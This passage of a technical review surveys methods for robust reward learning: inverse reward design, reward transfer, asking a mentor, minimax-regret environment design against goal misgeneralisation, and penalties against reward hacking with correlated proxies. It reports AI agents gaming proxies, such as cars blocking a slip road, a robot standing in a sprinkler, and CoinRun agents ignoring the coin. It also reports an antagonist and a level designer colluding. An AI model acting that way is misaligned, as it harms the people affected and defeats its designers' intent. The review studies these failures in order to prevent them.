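- The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. On lava, one of them reads "grass" and the other reads "target".
- The robot sees only 50 raw numbers for each cell, and the designer fits the proxy to 1,000 examples each of grass, dirt and target.
- The designer bases the proxy on a classifier that labels each cell as grass, dirt or target.

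In the first three versions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than one that optimised the proxy literally. In the version with two sensors, the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised, because weights on either sensor explained the proxy equally well. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of planning may be too pessimistic. The Lavaland robot chooses the worst sampled reward separately for each step, which can make a path look worse than it should, as with the path across grass and gravel. However, the paper found that choosing step by step worked substantially better than choosing one worst reward for the whole path, and it attributes this to the robot having only a limited sample of rewards.

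Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains has an independent one in ten chance of being dangerous under any sampled reward. In a sample of 50 rewards, there is a 98 per cent chance that each terrain is dangerous under at least one reward, but only a 5 per cent chance that all three are dangerous under the same reward. A robot that uses one reward for the whole path will therefore usually underestimate how bad crossing all three could be. The method of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it searches the whole consistent set for the worst weights.

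The Lavaland robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The paper gives the example of a giant pot of gold and suggests that the robot ask its designer further questions.

### Averaging over the consistent rewards

In a new environment, a learner can again pick one of the consistent rewards, average over all of them, or guard against the worst. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging because they consider picking one too optimistic, and guarding against the worst hard to compute and potentially too conservative.

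Giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed bounds favours some expert policies over others. To avoid this, they limit the best value achievable from each state and how much worse any action can be than the best one, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy is then optimal in the expert's environment for an equally large share of the rewards.

The average reward to plan for is the centroid of the consistent rewards within these limits. It has a simple formula. For an optimal expert who never randomises, after shifting and rescaling, their algorithm gives:

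- 1 for the expert's action in any state the expert visits;
- 0 for every other action in those states;
- 1/A for every action in the states the expert never visits, where A is the number of actions.

For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the centroid is log E(a | s), the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The learner can estimate it from demonstrations alone. For example, if an optimal expert visits 50 states, each in at least 5 per cent of runs, 138 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

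In a new environment, a learner that plans with the centroid tends to repeat the expert's actions, whatever they now lead to. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a grid with reversed movement controls, where "left" moved the learner right. The learner tried to reach states where it could press the same controls as the expert. With the two-button machine, it would still press the right-hand button after the engineer swapped the wiring. That is correct if the expert cared about the button, but not if the expert wanted to reach the charging room.

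The centroid does not make the learner cautious about unfamiliar states either. With five actions, each step in an unvisited state gives a reward of 0.2, while deviating from the expert's action in a familiar state gives zero. The learner may therefore enter unfamiliar states when it cannot repeat the expert's action in a familiar one. This is reasonable if good and bad surprises are about equally likely and equally large, but dangerous if the unfamiliar states could contain lava.

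Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid is optimal in the expert's own environment if their model of the expert is correct. They have no such guarantee for new environments, where even the equal treatment of policies may fail. Their simulations illustrate what the policy does but do not measure its return under a true reward.

### When a learned reward transfers

One demonstration after the rewiring could show whether the expert values the button or the room, which more demonstrations on the original machine cannot do. Evidence from a second environment can therefore reduce the need for caution. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies how different the two environments have to be.

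Suppose two entropy-regularised experts share the same reward but act in different environments. In each environment, some changes to the reward leave the expert's policy unchanged. If adding a constant is the only change that does so in both environments, then perfect knowledge of the two policies determines the reward up to a constant. The recovered reward then transfers to any dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is not enough when the learner has a limited number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, the next state doesn't depend on the action, and in the second it depends on it only slightly. The condition holds, but the experts have almost no influence over where they go, so their behaviour reveals very little about the reward, and the opposite reward fits both experts nearly perfectly.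 A learner that plans with the opposite reward does badly in an environment where its actions strongly affect the next state.

They therefore measure how much the two environments differ by an angle θ, which is zero if some shift other than a constant goes unnoticed in both. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

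ε / sin²(θ/2)

Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 91 times larger. The constant can also be very large, because with the usual entropy term it grows exponentially with 1 / (1 − γ). The result is therefore more useful for choosing environments than for calculating how many demonstrations are enough. A reward learned from a single expert still transfers approximately to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original ones.

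An experiment tested the theory on a grid where wind pushed the learner off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. A stronger wind made the two environments more different and, as the theory predicts, the learned reward transferred better both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with scrambled controls.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environment to observe the expert in. This is useful when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to get. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration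 in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any new environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is a bias from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias, and the bound on it grows with the square of the largest weights the designer allows.

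They then tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations on 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" column, the ten training environments differed from each other by similar amounts. In the "uneven" column, some were nearly alike and others very different.

| Method | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
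| Choosing environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments helped most when some were more alike than others, because cycling through them used many demonstrations on near-duplicates. Inferring a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the expert, even though people usually infer a reward because it should transfer better. The experts were simulated and behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so real demonstrations would probably transfer less well.

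In a further test with 100 random mazes, choosing environments from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In the open ones, the expert moved at random, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another.

Estimation errors can also carry over into the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) resolves the ambiguity by assumption, for example by fixing the reward for giving a patient no treatment. It then compares a method that learns the reward before planning with one that does both together. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with few demonstrations, the joint method predicted how well patients would do much more accurately, reducing the mean squared error in the estimated values from 83.4 to 6.7.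 It was barely better at choosing treatments, with regret falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

### Asking for help

A cautious learner may do nothing if every route is uncertain. Suppose the robot in the terrain example has no detour, reaching the goal is worth 2, and standing still earns 0. The direct path earns 2 − 3 = −1 in the worst case, so a maximin robot stays where it is, even though it would earn 1 by taking the path if the terrain were harmless.

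Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, describes a similar problem as "blindness to success". He combined inverse reward design with questions about which of several proxies works best in each environment of a batch. In the early stages, the cautious robot stayed near its starting point and earned much less than it could have. Its performance improved abruptly once the answers had nearly identified the true reward, which took about ten answers with ten environments in each batch. An earlier method that asked about a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. A program that knew the true reward answered all the questions, which people would find harder.

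A maximin learner has no reason to ask such questions. In the original terrain example, suppose a maximin robot can give up 0.1 of reward to learn w. In the worst case the answer is −1, so the robot still takes the detour and ends up with −1.7 instead of −1.6. A robot that minimises its largest regret would give up as much as 0.91 to learn w. An averaging robot that gives w = −1 a probability of 0.3, and otherwise expects 0, would give up as much as 0.42. A maximin learner therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask.

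Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, provide one. Their agent can hand over any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent considers many possible models of the world, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. When it acts for itself, it follows these steps:

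1. Rank the models from most to least probable.
2. Keep models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds β.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value under those models is highest.

The choice of β determines which dangers the agent considers. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the unknown terrain is deadly only in the last one. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two and ignores the danger, but with β = 0.97 it keeps all three.

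To decide whether to ask for help, the agent picks a plausible model of the world and a plausible model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor takes over for that step. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2. If the mentor would earn 0.7 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, the agent asks with probability 0.15. If its worst-case value is 0.6, the probability falls to 0.05. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

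The agent thus considers what the mentor might plausibly achieve when deciding whether to ask, and the worst case when deciding whether to act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely ever to cause an unprecedented event from a broad class, which the designer does not need to list in advance. If crossing the unknown terrain or picking up the pot of gold is such an event, the agent is very unlikely to do it before the mentor does.

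These guarantees hold only if the models the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's policy. No computer could run this idealised agent in general, so practical versions would have to approximate it. The agent also observes its rewards, including while the mentor is acting. A learner that never sees the true reward could learn about it only from the mentor's choices, which are further demonstrations and may be as ambiguous as the original ones.

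## Choosing training environments by worst-case regret

An agent trained on the correct reward can also go wrong in a new environment. It may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training, and may keep pursuing it just as skilfully when the two no longer coincide. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. One remedy is to look for training environments where the agent earns much less reward than it could, because the agent's goal often differs from the reward there.

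### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, giving 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. But moving right earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

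The success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small lead may have come from dying or getting stuck less often.

More varied training can fix this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near the upper right corner. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

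Seeing the reward may not help either. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe its negative reward.

### A known reward and an unknown environment

In the methods covered so far, the designer does not know the reward, and an imagined adversary picks the least favourable candidate. Here the designer knows and trusts the reward, and the adversary picks the level (one complete layout of the environment) on which the agent trains.

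In the two-route example, no policy could bring its largest regret below 6.7, because the learner could not see which reward was true. But a mouse in a maze can see where the cheese is, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and reduce its worst-case regret to zero.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use this to compare two ways of training. Their running example is a mouse whose true goal is to reach the cheese and whose proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. They classify levels by what happens to a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly:

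- In a non-distinguishing level, every such policy is also optimal under the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other.
- In a distinguishing level, at least one such policy falls short of the best possible return under the true goal by more than some amount C. This is typically the case when the cheese is elsewhere.

Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and a larger share β of deployment levels are. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops at a policy within ε of the best score.

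If training maximises the average return and α is no more than ε, it can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. After deployment, its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the average loss is at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 after deployment.

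Training that minimises the largest regret cannot stop at such a policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. Training stops within ε of that, so the policy it finds has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. An average over levels cannot exceed the largest value in any of them. The policy's average loss after deployment is therefore at most ε, whatever the mixture of levels.

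The share α does not appear in this bound. A policy that ignores the cheese may lose very little on average, but an adversary that maximises regret will show it only levels where ignoring the cheese causes high regret. If the adversary only comes within δ of the largest regret, the bound becomes ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal for every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of the minimax regret solution.

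The result about average return shows only that training can end with the wrong goal, not that it will. Which goal an agent learns also depends on which features it detects most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then let them choose between other pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time. Relying on a general rule about which goal an agent will learn would therefore be risky. Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted through a second, so how early an agent meets distinguishing levels may matter.

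### Searching for levels with high regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general approach, called unsupervised environment design. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and a program chooses the levels. The simplest version, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, which trains the policy to maximise its average return. Other versions choose levels based on the current policy, for instance by looking for those where its regret is highest.

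Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues therefore train a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. They estimate regret as the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return, and use this difference as the reward for the program that designs the levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods that do not train a program to design levels:

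- **Prioritised level replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates their regret and keeps those with the highest. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the changed versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

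Each method was run with two measures of regret. The practical one is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return there. The other replaces that highest achieved return with the true best return, which a separate program calculates by solving the level. That is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

### Results in three grid worlds

In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in the maze in distinguishing levels. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the proxy goal is to reach a dish, which usually has the cheese on it. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes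 time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation needed a share of about 10 per cent to learn the intended goal in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, and about 1 per cent in *Cheese on a Dish*. With smaller shares, they learned the proxy goal instead, pursuing it competently in distinguishing levels while still doing well in ordinary ones.

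The regret-based methods remained robust at much smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In *Cheese in the Corner*, all of them were robust at 1 per cent, and some were robust at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true best return, was robust in all three grid worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The methods could work with such small shares because their stores of levels, except in one case, contained a larger proportion of distinguishing levels than the training distribution did.

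The exception was *Keys and Chests* with the practical measure of regret. The agent is unlikely to open many of the few chests by chance, so the highest return it has achieved is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. This made both replay and ACCEL worse at choosing which levels to keep. ACCEL was affected more and did worse than domain randomisation, probably because it could also copy the wrong levels.

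Every method also stops finding distinguishing levels when they become too rare. When their share is zero, replay has none to amplify. ACCEL still succeeded at zero when it could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. Even policies that did well overall failed at particular cheese positions.

Two details of the experiments affect how far the comparison can be trusted. First, the agent in *Cheese on a Dish* received the dish's position six times over and the cheese's only once, which made the proxy goal easier to learn. When it received each position once, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomisation. Second, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to train, because they also have to play levels to score them, but the extra time does not explain the result. Longer training eventually made domain randomisation robust in *Cheese on a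 Dish* when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, as the theory predicts if more training reduces ε. At lower shares, domain randomisation still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

### Estimating regret

Much of the recent work on environment design concerns better estimates of regret. An estimate that relies on an antagonist can be misleading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the method of Dennis and colleagues in a collection of unexpected AI behaviour because the antagonist and the level designer learned to collude. The designer had found a way to tell the antagonist from the protagonist that the researchers could not fully explain.

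*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating regret from the agent's own predictions of its return. Suppose the agent is a mouse that expects to earn 0.3 at the start of a level, then reaches a square from which it expects 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the best policy can earn at least 0.8, because it could go to that square and continue as the mouse would. The regret is therefore at least 0.5. This reasoning holds if moves have predictable results and the mouse's expectations are accurate. Because learned predictions may be too high, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

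Their estimate led to better results than two common alternatives in mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key to unlock a door. They also trained a program to build each maze as the agent explored it. This method worked substantially better than replay in larger mazes, though training took about four times as long. They tested whether agents could solve unfamiliar mazes but did not include a misleading proxy goal.

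Scoring unsolved levels as zero could be a serious weakness against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always runs past the cheese never solves the levels that would correct it, so those levels score zero even though their true regret is close to 1. The practical measure in the grid-world experiments has the same problem, because the mouse's highest return in such a level is zero.

Some methods avoid estimating regret. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by their "learnability". If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Choosing levels this way may build skills well, but it seems less suitable for correcting a wrong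 goal. If a mouse finds the cheese by chance in 2 per cent of attempts, the level's learnability is about 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. Its regret is about 0.98, and the practical measure would detect this after a single success.

### Levels that nobody can solve

An adversary could instead choose the levels where the agent earns least, which corresponds to maximin. But some levels are unsolvable, such as those where walls completely surround the cheese. Every policy earns zero there, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer a mouse that finds the cheese in all the other levels to one that never moves.

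Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the same replay methods. For most training mixtures in *Cheese in the Corner*, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents then failed even in levels with the cheese in the corner, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

Regret avoids this because a level where no policy can earn anything has zero regret. Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse that reaches the cheese within the 128-step limit earns between 0.88 and 1, and one that never reaches it earns 0. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible therefore has regret of at most 0.12. A policy that fails in any solvable level has regret of at least 0.88 there, so minimax regret rules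 it out.

Some recent methods still minimise return. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model proposes several changes to the current level, and the program keeps the version where the agent does worst. A designer who uses this rule needs another way to keep the levels solvable.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the maximin criterion but heavily penalises the adversary for choosing a level where no policy can earn at least λ. In the paper's example, a robot decides whether to look for a bowl that may be in the left, middle or locked right-hand cabinet. Suppose finding the bowl earns 2 on the left and 1 in the middle, a failed search earns −1, and not searching earns 0. An ordinary maximin robot never searches, because the bowl might be in the locked cabinet. With λ = 1, the adversary no longer gains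 by choosing that cabinet, so the robot always searches.

Under minimax regret, the robot instead searches two thirds of the time. If it searches with probability p, its regret is p if the bowl is in the locked cabinet and 2(1 − p) if the bowl is on the left, and these are equal at p = 2/3. This policy makes sense if the cabinet might be locked after deployment, but not if the locked cabinet exists only because the simulator is too permissive. In tests on a grid world and three simulated control tasks, Lanier and colleagues' method achieved higher worst-case returns among feasible levels than minimax regret did. The designer has to choose λ, though, and if it is too high, the adversary will avoid levels that are difficult but possible.

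### Regret that no policy can avoid

The robot in this example has some regret whatever it does, because it cannot see where the bowl is. Unavoidable regret like this can stop an agent from learning anything else. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two kinds of level. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent cannot tell which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. In an ordinary maze, the agent can see the goal and earns 0.9 for reaching it.

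In the T-shaped mazes, the agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives it an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. Its regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. A policy that fails in every ordinary maze can still be optimal by minimax regret.

This weakens the protection against goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when the agent cannot see everything, the bound on its loss after deployment grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret in the levels it meets after deployment. If those levels are all ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The agent can lose at most 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so the bound guarantees nothing.

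Beukman and colleagues' solution is to apply minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it follows this policy in those levels.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing only the agent's behaviour in other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

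The agent first learns to choose at random in the T-shaped mazes, then learns to solve the ordinary ones. No round increases the overall worst-case regret. However, if an ordinary maze looks identical to a T-shaped one at first, the agent has to behave as it would in the T-shaped maze until it can tell them apart. In practice, training also can't continue until every level has had its turn. Beukman and colleagues' approximate version did much better than standard regret-based training on tasks with a lot of unavoidable regret.

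### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee against goal misgeneralisation holds only if the designer's search can generate distinguishing levels, though nobody has to know the proxy goal or recognise these levels in advance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment, a training process that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The designer then needs another safeguard, such as an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

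Such levels are easier to generate in a simulator than in the real world, and the search now works for larger models. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) looks for feasible environments in which robot-control models fail. Further training on these environments raised success rates on difficult test sets by up to 44 per cent but slightly reduced performance on the standard tasks. The search targets failures of any kind, so the improvement does not show whether the models had been pursuing a wrong goal.

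The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, which are unusual situations that the designer is least likely to have considered when writing it. Suppose a camera detects whether the mouse has found cheese, but misclassifies yellow soap as cheese. In a level with soap but no reachable cheese, a mouse that ignores the soap appears to have high regret. The adversary will select such levels and train the mouse to fetch soap, which it might rarely have encountered under domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in these rare levels.

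## Optimising a proxy reward with a worst-case guarantee

A designer often has only a proxy reward that seems to work. For example, a traffic engineer might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, because high speeds and short journeys go together when people drive normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained cars this way in a simulation of a motorway junction. The cars learned to block the slip road, which raised the average speed by letting motorway traffic flow freely but left the drivers on the slip road stuck.

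Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. But the proxy can be wrong by any amount about behaviour that the reference policy never shows. A learned reward meets the requirement, with a correlation of at least 0.8, if its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20 per cent of the true reward's variance.

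The definition fitted all five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues tried:

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards speed instead of short journeys.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy measures financial cost instead of health.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a grid, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
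- **Chatbot:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

In each task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy alone produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The method of Laidlaw and colleagues, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy but penalises the policy for visiting states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits. It maximises

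(average proxy reward) − λ · √χ²

where χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure μ is from the reference policy's, μ_ref. With both scaled to sum to one,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

According to the theory, λ should be σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

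The usual penalty in language-model training differs in two ways. First, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which penalises actions that are rare under the reference policy less heavily than χ² does. If a policy takes an action 20 per cent of the time and the reference policy takes it 1 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.43 and χ² is 3.6. If the reference policy takes the action 0.1 per cent of the time, the KL divergence roughly doubles to 0.88, but χ² rises to about 40.

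Second, the usual penalty compares the policies' actions in each state, not how often they reach each state, and small differences in action can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one from which it can't return, while another policy has a 2 per cent chance. Their actions are almost the same, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' example, with γ = 0.99, the difference cuts the good state's share of the time from a half to a third. They use examples like this to prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, since its actions don't affect which prompts it sees.

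ORPO estimates the occupancy penalty by training a classifier as GAIL does, with the reference policy in place of the expert. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio μ / μ_ref for each state-action pair, and ORPO lowers the reward wherever this ratio is high.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best setting for each kind of penalty:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
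|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.9 | – |

Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising actions in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best settings using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do.

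### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimises one proxy and adds a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead applies maximin over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy.

Let P denote the proxy, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let avg denote an average over the reference policy's states and actions, weighted by μ_ref. The derivation has five steps.

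**1. Define the set.** It contains every reward R with

avg(R) = 0, avg(R²) = 1 and avg(R · P) = r

The first two conditions fix the zero point and the scale. The reference policy has value zero under every reward in the set, so maximin maximises the worst-case advantage over it. The true reward may have a different mean and standard deviation, but this doesn't change which policy is best.

**2. Change the measure.** The set depends on the reference policy's behaviour, but the value depends on the new policy's. The ratio L(s, a) = μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) connects them:

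value under R = Σ μ · R = Σ μ_ref · L · R = avg(L · R)

The normalised proxy gain is therefore E = avg(L · P). Similarly, χ² = avg(L²) − 1.

**3. Separate what the proxy explains.** Any reward in the set has the form R = rP + √(1 − r²) · U, where U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The ratio splits in the same way, as L = 1 + E · P + D. Here D is the part of the change in behaviour that does not follow the proxy. It has mean 0, is uncorrelated with P, and has variance χ² − E². Multiplying the two expressions gives

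value under R = rE + √(1 − r²) · avg(U · D)

**4. Find the worst reward.** The adversary can choose only U. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, avg(U · D) is lowest when U is a negative multiple of D, which gives

R*(s, a) = r · P − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − E · P) / √(χ² − E²)

The worst reward is therefore low wherever the policy has increased its visits by more than the proxy explains.

**5. Substitute it back.** The policy's guaranteed gain over the reference policy is

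r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to reach the same formula.

Suppose a reference policy chooses equally among four actions. The proxy is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and the correlation r is 0.4. A policy that always takes A and one that chooses equally between A and B both have a proxy gain of 1, but the correlation fixes only the average true reward of A and B, at 0.4. Under the worst reward for the first policy, A earns −0.90 and B earns 1.70, so that policy could do much worse than the reference. The second policy earns 0.4 under every reward in the set.

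### When a gain is certain

If E is positive, the guaranteed gain is above zero only when

χ² < E² / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.4 and E = 1, the upper limit on χ² is about 1.19. Since χ² can never be less than E², the policy has to keep it between 1 and 1.19 to guarantee a gain. A policy with χ² = 1.1 has a guaranteed gain of 0.11, while one with χ² = 4 could lose 1.19. With r = 0.9 the upper limit rises to 5.3, so a good proxy leaves much more room to change behaviour.

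Laidlaw and colleagues prove an earlier bound, (E − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r, which becomes positive at the same limit as the newer formula. The newer formula therefore certifies no additional policies, but it gives the exact worst case. For the policy that splits its time between A and B, the earlier bound guarantees 0.21 and the newer formula guarantees 0.4.

A guaranteed gain is always possible if the policy can increase its visits to each state-action pair in proportion to the proxy, as this policy does. Then χ² equals E², and the guarantee is rE. But the environment may not allow this, for instance if the proxy depends mostly on the starting state. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain.

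### Results in the five tasks

Liu and colleagues compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO on the same five tasks, and with a version of ORPO whose classifier they had trained for longer. They also tested a linear version of Max-Min on two tasks. Each return is in standard deviations of the reward it measures, and the reference policy scores zero on every measure.

| Task and method | True return | Proxy return | Worst-case return |
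|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: ORPO | 16.9 | 3.4 | −19,600 |
| Traffic: ORPO, better classifier | 10.3 | 1.4 | −13,500 |
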